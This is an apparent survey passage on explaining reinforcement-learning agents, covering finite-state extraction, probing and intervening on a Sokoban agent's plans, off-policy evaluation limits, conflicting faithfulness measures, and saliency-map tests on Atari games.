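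They then applied it to Atari agents. For Pong, step 6 reduced about 380 states to three or four without lowering the perfect score of 21. Each observation led to the same state whatever the previous state had been, so this machine needed no memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway had only one observation symbol, so their actions did not depend on what was on the screen. In Freeway, the agent moved up at every step.

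In Breakout, the original agent scored 773, while the machines scored between 377 and 423. After clearing the first wall of bricks, the machine failed to press the button that continues the game. Koul and colleagues attribute such failures to poor reconstruction of rare situations. Someone studying this machine would therefore be studying a different and worse policy than the original agent's.

### Which decisions affect the score?

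In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found the smallest machines hard to interpret because a single state could cover game situations with nothing obvious in common. They therefore skipped step 6 and instead collapsed every stretch in which the machine simply went from one state to the next, leaving only the *decision points*, where the next state depends on the observation.

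They then tested whether these decisions mattered. Their method, *functional pruning*, removes one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and makes the machine follow the most common branch instead. If performance stays within a set tolerance, the branch stays out. These are some of the results:

| Task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
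| Ms. Pacman | 43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

After pruning, the machines for all seven Atari games studied had no decision points left. They played a fixed sequence of actions without using the screen and scored as well as before. Before pruning, one Pong machine chose between three loops based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. A saliency map would highlight the ball, and a viewer would probably conclude that the agent was tracking it. But the machine still scored 21 when it always followed the same loop.

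This description and the earlier finding that the Pong machine reacts to the screen and has no memory can both fit the same behaviour, although they seem to contradict each other. These versions of the games contain no randomness, so the screen and the number of steps played carry much the same information, and a policy can rely on either.

Pruning only tests whether the agent needs an observation to keep its score, but an agent can use an observation it doesn't need. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an odd or even number. An explanation of how the driver reaches the shop can leave out the temperature, but the temperature is why the driver took this route today.

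The machine for Lunar Lander, which has random elements, kept nearly all its decision points, so the observations mattered in that game. Danesh and colleagues had less success with random versions of the Atari games, where different episodes produced mostly different states and the machines became hard to analyse. This is a serious limitation for partially observed tasks, many of which are random.

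*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) adapts the compression method to partially observed environments. Once the memory has a finite number of states, a model checker can pair each memory state with each environment state and calculate exact probabilities for the extracted machine. This calculation still requires the environment's dynamics, and its results apply to the original network only to the extent that the machine matches it.

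### Learning a machine of the environment

The same kind of machine can describe the environment instead of the agent. For the T-maze, Deb and colleagues use a machine that has a starting state and two copies of the maze, one for each cue. The junction appears in both copies, so the observation at the junction corresponds to two states. Their algorithm learns such machines from recorded episodes.

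Muškardin and colleagues arrange the recorded sequences of actions and observations in a tree. They merge two points in the tree if both have the same current observation and the same actions lead to statistically similar futures. The merged tree is a state machine, and the agent then learns Q-values for each combination of observation and machine state.

In one task, an agent walks through an office but sees only the number of the room it is in. Without the machine, its Q-values in room 4 for up, down, left and right were almost the same, at 24.7, 24.5, 23.3 and 24.8. In one of the learned states for that room, they were 97.3, 74.1, 78.2 and 93.8, clearly favoring up. An explainer could use this state to explain the move, but would have to work out what the state means, since its only label is "s10".

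The machine can also leave out the cue if the T-maze recordings come from an agent that always turns correctly. Such recordings contain no left turns after a right cue, so they never show that the same turn can have different results, and the method may merge the two copies of the maze. Muškardin and colleagues' guarantee that the method eventually finds the right machine assumes that every action always has some chance of being taken and that the number of possible belief states is finite.

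### Reading and changing a Sokoban agent's plans

A more direct way to test an explanation of an agent's memory is to change the memory and see what the agent does. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent sees the whole board, but its recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, so the study is still a good example of how to read and test an agent's internal state.

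The agent learned without an environment model. Bush and colleagues tested whether it still plans, meaning that it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates their consequences and acts on the result. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read the network's activations for one square of the board. One probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if at all, and the other predicts the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Both were far more accurate than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move, the predictions improved during the wait, as expected if it were refining a plan.

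A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations. Each probe has a vector w_k for each possible answer k, such as "left" or "never". Adding it to the activations g at one square,

g′ = g + w_k

should make the network represent that answer there. They built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route, so they added "never" along it and a direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a comparison, they used random vectors of similar size:

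| Layer of the network | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the third layer, the probe vectors clearly control which route the agent takes. The evidence for the box's route in the first layer is weaker. Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success rates for the agent's route had standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points, so some must have worked much of the time. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. Bush and colleagues also show examples in which the plan decoded by the probes changed along with the behaviour, which disturbance alone would explain less well.

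Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a similar network and found that they could read its plans without probes. Individual "path channels", each a grid of activations covering the board, represent movement in one direction. Erasing what 59 path channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

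They argue that probes find a representation that predicts behaviour but doesn't cause it, because probes also give weight to channels that are merely correlated with the plan. They tested this by trying to make the agent take a different action. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for probe vectors. But for box movement the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%, so those probes had found something very close to the cause.

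Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the network builds a plan. Some of its weights extend paths forward from the boxes, and others extend them backward from the targets. When the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards could solve a 40 × 40 level. This result supports their account more than a good prediction would, because they used the account to decide which weights to change.

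AI systems can now do part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms plans. The team had no web access and was not told what Bush and colleagues had found. On average, it recovered 75.8% of the original study's 11 findings. It was better at probing than at interventions, and it missed that the Sokoban agent searches from both ends. The language models may have encountered the published study in training, but other systems built on the same models recovered only 6–19% of the findings, so remembering the study was probably not enough to produce the team's result.

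An explainer could apply the same procedure to the T-maze agent by training a probe to read the cue from the agent's memory at the junction, adding the vector for the opposite cue to that memory, and checking whether the agent turns the other way. In Sokoban, the labels for training the probes came from what the agent did later, but labels for a hidden state have to come from a simulator or from logs that record more than the agent observed.

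Even if the turn reversed, the vector might represent a plan for the next move rather than a belief about the maze. In an agent that always turns correctly, "the goal is on the left" and "turn left" occur together in every episode. To distinguish them, the explainer needs a task in which the same belief can lead to different moves, such as a maze where a barrier sometimes forces the agent to reach the left goal through the right arm.

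## Why explanations made without an environment model are hard to check

An explainer with an editable simulator can easily add a barrier to the T-maze to test an explanation. Someone who has only the agent and some recordings can still produce explanations, but may have no way to check whether they are right.

Explanations made without an environment model are hard to check for five reasons. There is seldom a correct explanation to compare them with. Recordings can't distinguish policies that act alike for different reasons. Altered inputs can distinguish them, but those inputs may never occur in practice. Checking claims about consequences requires runs that nobody recorded. The usual measures of faithfulness give conflicting results.

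### No answer key

Researchers test a classifier by comparing its labels with the correct ones. They usually can't test an explanation this way, because if they knew why the network braked, they wouldn't need the explanation. They can do it only in artificial cases. Koul and colleagues used small tasks for which they knew the correct finite-state machine, and Olson and colleagues made an agent that couldn't see its own ship, so they knew what was wrong with it. A method that passes such a test may still fail on an agent whose workings nobody knows.

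Without a known correct explanation to compare against, it is easy to accept any explanation that fits what the agent did. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of these came with further experimental evidence, and for one of them this was just more saliency maps from other runs of the game. Some claims were impossible to test. One was that the agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong.

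An explanation can be tested without a known correct answer to compare it with. Scientists usually work without one, and they test explanations by checking what they predict. If the car brakes because of a pedestrian, it shouldn't brake when the pedestrian is absent and everything else is the same. But it is hard to produce that situation to test the prediction.

### Same actions, different reasons

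Beechey and colleagues describe two agents that could drive the car in their road-sign example. Agent A follows the arrow and ignores the distance. Agent B can use either, so at the first junction it turns right if it sees a right arrow or a distance of 10 miles. When the whole sign is visible, the two agents make the same turn at every junction. If someone covers the arrow at the first junction, A picks a direction at random, but B still turns right.

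These are the Shapley values for turning right at that junction:

| | Credit for the arrow | Credit for the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, from its behaviour with parts of the sign covered | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent B, from its behaviour with parts of the sign covered | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Either agent, from visited states alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |

SVERL gives the last row because it fills in missing features from states that the agent visits. That row correctly describes what B uses, but not what A uses. More recordings wouldn't help, since both agents would produce the same ones. The earlier policies that used only x or only y had the same problem, and the value-ambiguity theorem is a related result about the futures behind a Q-value.

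Reading the network's weights doesn't automatically solve this. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants with

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. A gradient explanation returns the two weights, which expose the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, tax, which is always 40% of income, and adds this term to the score:

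1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax)

The term is zero for every real applicant, so it changes no decisions. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, which makes gender look unimportant.

Anders and colleagues also prove a general version for inputs that have D dimensions when real data vary in only d of them. For any classifier and any target explanation, there is a second classifier that gives the same output on all the data and whose gradients are close to the target. If every score is scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error between the gradients and the target is at most d/D. If 80 × 80 images varied in only ten ways, the error would be at most 10/6,400, or about 0.0016.

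The theorem assumes that the data form a smooth surface, and the frames of a game may not form one. The classifiers were also altered deliberately to deceive. But ordinary training doesn't determine how a network responds in directions the data never vary in, so a gradient map may partly reflect accidents of training even when the developer is honest.

### Tests that are realistic and tests that separate

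The input (0, 1) would immediately separate a policy that uses x from one that uses y. It is also a state that neither policy visits, and this is no coincidence. Let D now stand for the set of states that two policies visit. If

π₁(s) = π₂(s) for every s in D

then any state that separates them must lie outside D. An explainer who tests only visited states can't distinguish the policies, and one who tests other states has to interpret how a network responds to something it may never have encountered.

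How serious this is depends on why the agent never visited the state. A car that always keeps to the middle of the road could still be pushed to the edge by a gust of wind. Testing it there is realistic, and the result matters for safety whatever it reveals about why the car drives as it does. A Pong frame with a blurred ball can't occur in the game. A good environment model can distinguish these cases, but recordings of the agent can't because they contain neither state.

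A model's response to an impossible input can be badly misleading. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a hypothetical classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels as a dog. Blacking out pixels to explain why it recognised a dog would partly measure its response to black pixels. The paper also describes how Slack and colleagues could manipulate a model's Shapley explanations by training a version that differed from the original only on unrealistic inputs. *ReShap* (2026) raises the same concern about masking an agent's features.

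Beechey and colleagues avoid undefined states, so their method can't tell Agent A from Agent B. The learned version by Beechey and Şimşek has the same limit, because their proof that it can recover exact Shapley values covers only states the policy visits.

Elashkin and Grumberg instead query the policy on every nearby state and describe the result as having "100% fidelity". That claim holds for the policy's actions, but is harder to defend for the conclusions they draw. In one small grid, they found a state where almost any change of position or direction stopped the agent from moving forward, and they concluded that minor noise in the environment would make the agent turn. The queries provide no evidence that the environment ever produces such noise.

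An altered input can look realistic even if the environment would never produce it. Olson and colleagues asked people whether generated frames came from the real game, but a frame that looks perfect can still show an arrangement of enemies that never occurs in the game.

Impossible inputs can still be informative. Suppose an explainer replaces the arrow on the road sign in turn with a blank, a random pattern and an arrow pointing the other way, and the car turns right every time. This is good evidence that the car didn't need the arrow, because the three replacements are unlikely to mislead in the same way. If the car's response depends on the replacement, the test is much less informative.

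### Checking a what-if claim from logs

Suppose the explanation for a lane change is that braking for five steps would probably have caused a collision. This is a claim about what would have happened on the road, so testing the network cannot confirm it. Without an environment model, the explainer has to find cases in the logs where the car braked for five steps from a similar state.

If the logged policy brakes 10% of the time, independently at each step, the probability of this is

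0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 attempts. To estimate a collision risk of 5% to within about four percentage points, the explainer needs around 100 such cases, and therefore about ten million attempts. With a simulator that can return to the state, 100 runs would do. Checking a claim about braking only once would take about 1,000 attempts, but a single changed action often makes little difference to what happens. If the logged policy never brakes in that state, no amount of data is enough.

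Importance weighting, the method behind the off-policy estimates for the sepsis policy, doesn't avoid this problem. It weights each record by multiplying, over all its actions, the new policy's probability of the action divided by the logged policy's. For "brake five times", each recorded brake multiplies the weight by 1/0.1 = 10, and any other action multiplies it by zero. One record in 100,000 gets a weight of 100,000, and the rest get zero. The estimate is correct on average, but with 1,000 records it will almost always be zero.

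The problem also affects policies that differ only slightly. Let ρ be the ratio for one decision. Its average under the logged policy is always 1, and its average square, M, is greater than 1 if the policies differ. If the ratios at different steps are independent, the variance of the weight after T decisions is

Var(w) = Mᵀ − 1

Suppose doctors choose equally often between two drugs, and a new policy chooses the first with probability 0.6. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, so M = 0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04. As a rule of thumb, N weighted records are worth about N/(1 + Var(w)) ordinary ones:

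| Decisions per record | Variance of the weight | What 1,000 records are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 962 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 676 |
| 50 | 6.1 | 141 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 20 |

*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that exponential growth doesn't require independent steps, although the proof makes other assumptions about the environment and the ratios. The paper also shows that almost every weight shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer, even though the average stays at 1. In the drug example, a record with 50 choices of each drug has a weight of 0.96⁵⁰, or about 0.13. Most estimates of a positive return will therefore be too low, and a few will be far too high.

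*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the long product by weighting each state and action according to how often the two policies reach them. Liu and colleagues show that, with exact weights, the variance can grow with only the square of the episode's length. In short episodes, the variance can still be higher than with ordinary weighting. In one of their two-step examples, it was 0.32 with this method and 0.23 with ordinary weighting. The exact weights also depend on the visited-state distributions, which are hard to estimate without the environment's transition probabilities.

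Hospital records can contain very little evidence for checking a learned policy. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tested a learned sepsis policy on the records of 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had received exactly the treatments it recommended. These patients were not typical, since they stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients.

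Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. In one analysis, it seemed to outperform every other policy because only untreated patients counted towards its estimate, and they were less ill to begin with.

Some estimators combine the weights with a learned model of the return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tested this in a simulation with episodes of 16 decisions. It found no detectable bias when only one of the value model and the estimated action probabilities was wrong, but clear bias when both were. The agent's own Q-values cannot replace missing records. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) warns that Q-values learned from fixed data can be too high for actions missing from the data, and those are often the actions a what-if question is about.

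### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

A numerical measure of faithfulness might seem to offer a way out, but there are many such measures and they can rank the same explanations differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrite eight of them in a common form:

Faith(e) = 𝒜_{ω∼ν} [ ℓ(ω) ]

Here e is the explanation, ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, ℓ scores the model's response to each one, and 𝒜 combines the scores, usually by averaging. Three of the measures are:

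- *infidelity*, the average squared difference between the changes in output that the explanation predicts and the actual changes
- *sufficiency*, how much the output falls if only the most important features remain
- *comprehensiveness*, how much it falls if those features are removed.

In their example, a model has four features and an output of 20, which could be a car's score for braking. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importance to the features:

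| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one measure. The one that perfectly predicts the effect of removing a single feature ranks last on the other two, because the features interact. Feature 1 matters most when all the others are present, but features 1 and 2 alone give an output of only 1.

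Such disagreement also occurs in practice. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two measures of whether a language model's written explanations were faithful disagreed on 48% of cases in one data set, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The rate ranged from 36% to 54% depending on the model. A developer who can choose the measure after seeing the results therefore has a good chance of finding one that favours their method.

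Shanklin and colleagues think the measures test different claims, rather than one being correct and the others faulty. They therefore think an evaluator should decide which claim the explanation makes, choose the comparisons, scoring and averaging to suit its use, and report the reasons for these choices.

They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. The notice may divide responsibility fairly, but it is poor advice for someone who wants to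 improve their application or find an error in it.

This account covers predictive models, not agents, and leaves out tests that change the model itself. For an agent, the evaluator must also choose which output to measure (an action probability, a Q-value or a return) and whether each comparison covers one step or a whole episode. Measures that remove features can also rely on unrealistic inputs.

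### What the replies leave unsolved

Many questions concern only the states an agent visits, and recordings are enough to answer them. A warehouse manager who wants to know what a robot will do on an ordinary day doesn't need to know whether it uses x or y, since either answer gives the same predictions. Which one it uses matters when the warehouse gets a new layout in which x and y can differ. The manager can't tell from the old recordings what the robot will do there, and may not realise that anything relevant has changed.

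Another reply is that someone with full access to the network can run causal tests inside it, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent. An explainer could overwrite Agent A's internal distance signal and find that the agent still turns the same way. Such a test provides evidence about the agent's reasons that no recording could, and it doesn't require an environment model.

But changing only one signal may produce a combination that never arises when the network runs normally, which is the same problem as with unrealistic inputs. Comparing the result with the effect of random changes helps, but doesn't remove the problem. As another safeguard, for gradient maps, Anders and colleagues suggest keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary. The explainer can estimate these directions from recordings, but only for the kinds of states the recordings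 contain. None of these tests can establish what would have happened on the road if the car had braked.

The third reply is that an environment model has its own errors. Gottesman and colleagues built one from their hospital records, with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death. Because of discounting, a policy that kept every patient alive would have a value of about 50 for stays of average length. The model gave the learned policy a value of 70, which implies that nobody would die and that patients would leave in about half the usual time. The researchers also sorted patients' conditions into 100 clusters and learned a policy using those clusters. When they repeated this with different random starting points for the clustering, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments.

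These are good reasons not to trust an explanation just because it uses a model, but they don't make model-free explanations easier to check. A value of 70 is at least specific enough for someone to notice that it is absurd, and an explainer can compare a model's predictions with transitions the model hasn't seen. Neither check helps much with a treatment that doctors never gave to patients in a certain condition, because somebody would have to try the treatment to find out what it would have done.

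## Testing an explanation against the agent's behaviour

Tests can rule out many wrong explanations even when the correct one is unknown. Some need only the agent's network, so it makes sense to run these before the tests that need an editable environment.

### Stating a claim that could be false

A saliency map is neither true nor false until somebody states what it means. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for this:

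{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves its paddle to send the ball there. Writing out these steps makes the weak points easier to see. The bricks might matter for a reason unrelated to the tunnel, or the agent might recognise the tunnel without aiming at it.

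The template doesn't include a result that would refute the claim, so the explainer should add one before running any test. One claim that Atrey and colleagues collected is that an agent playing the racing game Enduro recognises dawn by the light grey sky and orange mountains, and gets ready early for the next race. The explainer could predict that the agent won't get ready early if the sky and mountains keep their night-time colours. If it still does, it must be using something else. If it doesn't, the claim passes the test, although the agent may need only one of the two colours.

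### Randomising the network's weights

An explanation of what an agent has learned should change when the agent loses what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a test for image classifiers in 2018. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output layer back, and made a new explanation after each step. If the explanation stays much the same, it can't be about what the network learned. A method that only outlined the objects on the screen would fail this test even if its maps looked sensible.

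In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André tested whether saliency maps change when layers of the agent's network are randomised. They compared five methods that make these maps by altering the input image, using 1,000 states from each of four games: Ms. Pacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Most of the methods passed. The clearest exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomised. That layer turns the network's internal features into a score for each action, so a map that hardly depends on it can't explain much about why the agent chose one action over another.

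Huber and colleagues then tried two modifications. Painting the patches black instead of blurring them made little difference. Measuring the change in only the chosen action's score, instead of in all the scores, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. This makes sense because the original formula adds up the changes for every action, and a patch that strongly affects the internal features will usually change some action's score even if the output weights are random.

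A method can also seem to fail because of the measure used to compare its maps. LIME's maps changed a lot by two measures of similarity but hardly at all by a third, which compares edges. LIME divides the frame into regions and gives every pixel in a region the same score, so the edges between regions stay in the same place whatever the network has learned.

Passing the test is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. If a perfect saliency map were reversed, so that the least important pixels became the brightest, it would still depend on the weights just as much as the original and would pass just as easily.

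### Removing what the explanation marks

If an explanation is right about which features matter, hiding those features should affect the agent more than hiding others. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, use four measures based on this idea and a fifth for stability:

| Measure | Change to the input | What it measures | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Set the K most important features to zero | How often the agent still takes the same action | Lower |
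| AUM | Set the K least important features to zero | How often the agent still takes the same action | Higher |
| PGI | Add a little noise to the K most important features | Average change in the network's output | Higher |
| PGU | Add a little noise to the K least important features | Average change in the network's output | Lower |
| RIS | Change the whole input slightly | Largest relative change in the explanation, divided by the relative change in the input | Lower |

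They combine the results of the first four over all values of K. Leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero, the stability measure is

RIS = max_{x′} ‖(e_x − e_{x′}) / e_x‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

where e_x is the explanation for input x, and x′ is a nearby input. If a single feature changes from 2.00 to 2.02 (by 1%) and its importance changes from 0.50 to 0.55 (by 10%), the ratio is 10.

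The benchmark has six environments. In Breakout and Pong, the input is an image. The other four use lists of features. Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and Flappy Bird have between 4 and 12 features, while Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game, has 520 features and 52 possible actions. These are some of the results for Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart:

| Method | AIM (lower is better) | AUM (higher is better) | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
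|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

TabularSHAP, proposed by Xiong and colleagues, fits decision trees to the agent's recorded actions and calculates Shapley values for the trees. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. When the test sets features to zero, TabularSHAP is the best of the seven methods and LIME is the worst on AIM. When the test adds noise instead, LIME does well, and TabularSHAP seems to rank features backwards, because noise in the features it ranks as unimportant changes the output more than noise in those it ranks as important. Across the four environments without images, TabularSHAP was best in seven of the eight comparisons that used zeros, and LIME was best in four of the eight that used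 noise.

One problem is that zero is an ordinary value, not a marker for missing information. In Cart Pole, a network given four zeros receives the state of a centred cart and an upright pole, both standing still.

In Flappy Bird, the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, so a network that always did nothing after losing some features would still match the agent's original action in about 91% of states. For six of the seven methods, the agent was more likely to keep its action when it lost the features the method rated important than when it lost those rated unimportant.

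The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Xiong and colleagues ranked features once by importance and once by its absolute value, then used whichever ranking gave the better result.

A worse problem is circularity. Suppose a method defines the importance of feature i as

w_i = |f(x) − f(x with feature i set to zero)|

and the test also sets the top feature to zero and measures the change in f. No other method can do better for K = 1, because this one chose its top feature by running the test. Its success reveals nothing about whether the feature would matter under noise, or whether the agent would act differently if the feature really changed in the environment. Xiong and colleagues suspect something similar behind LIME's results, since LIME and the noise measures both consider only the output for the chosen action.

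Huber and colleagues found how strong this effect can be. Their test starts with a completely covered frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, beginning with those that the saliency map ranks highest. After each step they record the agent's Q-value for its original action, divided by the value for the complete frame. If the map is good, the value should rise quickly. In Ms. Pacman, the average scores were:

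| Saliency map | Test covers the frame in black | Test covers the frame in noise |
|---|---|---|
| Made by covering patches in black | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Made by covering patches in grey | About the same as a random map | 2.98 |
| Random | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Changing only the colour of the patches took a method from best to no better than chance, or the reverse. The scores near 3 are also suspicious, because they seem to mean that the agent valued partly covered frames more highly than the complete one.

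No method did well on every version of the test. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps scored slightly higher than every method when the frames were full of noise and the researchers measured the chosen action's advantage, although scores varied far more between states than between methods. Every such test should therefore include a random explanation and hide features in at least two ways other than the method's own.

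Stability is easier to misread. An explanation that gave the same feature the same importance in every state would have a perfect RIS of zero and could still be wrong. A faithful explanation may also have to change suddenly. If a car brakes at 19 metres but not at 21, the reasons for its actions may differ at those distances. Instability is most worrying when the explanation changes a lot but the agent's output hardly changes.

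All five measures concern one decision at a time. Cheng and colleagues' survey describes a common test for longer behaviour, in which researchers remove the features or time steps that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. They also remove the uncritical ones, which should make little difference. The test takes the environment's response into account but requires a simulator. If performance hardly falls when the critical features or steps are removed, the explanation may be wrong, or the agent may have made up for the loss later in the episode.

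### Changing the game instead of the picture

Covering part of an image changes what the agent sees but not the game. Atrey and colleagues call this a *distortion* and distinguish it from two other kinds of intervention. A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the game's state but preserves the concept in the claim, as when a wall and its tunnel are moved sideways. A *fat-hand* intervention changes the concept along with other things that matter. For example, moving the player also changes which enemies are near and which routes are open. If the agent then acts differently, the explainer can't tell which change was responsible.

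Their 2019 study was the first to test claims based on agents' saliency maps in this way. Their survey, described earlier, drew on a pool of 90 papers and found further experimental evidence for only three of 46 claims. Annasamy and Sycara provided the evidence for two of these by changing the game's image. When they put an extra pellet next to Ms. Pacman's usual path, the agent passed it by, which supports their claim that it had memorised a route. When they turned a triangle of enemies in Space Invaders upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them.

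The third claim was that an agent playing Seaquest hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen was low. Atrey and colleagues describe the evidence for this as more saliency samples, but the passage they quote also reports that the agent mostly died of suffocation in new runs, which is better evidence than another saliency map.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own on trained agents, using the editable game replicas. For each claim, they made three kinds of saliency map: gradient maps, blur-based maps and maps made by hiding whole objects.

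In the Breakout test described earlier, the highlighting did not follow the tunnel. The highlighting on the tunnel became dimmer when the researchers moved the bricks to the left and brighter when they moved them to the right. The paddle was on the right, so the agent might have been responding to a tunnel near its paddle. To check, the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still didn't return. The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. The agent could still have learned to aim at a tunnel in one particular place.

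**The score in Amidar.** Amidar is a game similar to Ms. Pacman. The score on the screen was often as bright in the saliency maps as the player, so the agent might have been using it as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They kept it fixed at one value.
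- They started it at 3,000 and counted down.

Each version was run 50 times, and the first 1,000 steps were compared with normal play. The agent earned less in every version, usually because it died early, but the score stayed almost as bright on the maps. The changes in reward and in brightness were only weakly related. For the maps that hide objects, the correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so one change accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the other.

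Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these correlations were insignificant, but their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The discrepancy matters little, because the calculation seems to treat 1,000 successive moments of play as independent, and the correlations are weak regardless.

The maps were partly right. The agent played worse when the displayed score changed, so the score did affect its behaviour. But the maps didn't show which changes would hurt its play, or how. The results also don't confirm that the agent used the score as a guide. It might never have seen a score of 3,000 so early in a game, and an unfamiliar number could disrupt a network that normally makes little use of the score.

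Huber and colleagues later found another possible reason for bright scores. In the Atari games they used, most methods regularly highlighted the displayed score, which is a good indicator of the state's value. The exception was SARFA, which looks for changes specific to the chosen action. It did not highlight the score in any of the maps they inspected, and it was the best method at identifying what affected the action's advantage when the test covered frames in black. A bright score may therefore help to explain the agent's value estimate without explaining its choice.

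**Enemies in Amidar.** Enemies near the player seemed brighter, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first measured distance and brightness over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved the enemies closer and further away. They report finding no real relationship in either case, but the correlations in their tables are more interesting than that:

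| Type of map | Normal play, five enemies | After moving the enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding objects | −0.298 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Blurring patches | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |

A negative correlation means that closer enemies were brighter. With the blur-based maps, all five enemies had statistically significant negative correlations in normal play. Someone who had only recordings would have concluded that the claim was right. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one correlation remained significant, and it was weak (−0.126). In normal play, distance and brightness probably both depended on something else, such as where the player was on the board. There were fewer samples for the other four enemies, so the test could have missed a weak effect for them.

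Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but can't explain its behaviour by themselves. Their experiments support this for claims about tunnels, scores and enemies. But the enemy test, like the Breakout one, measured only whether the maps changed, although the claim was about behaviour. An agent might avoid nearby enemies even if the maps showed them no brighter than distant ones. Moving an enemy closer and recording whether the agent turns away would test the claim about behaviour. Atrey and colleagues also warn that their approach would not work well for repeated changes when the agent has memory, since it may remember what it saw before.

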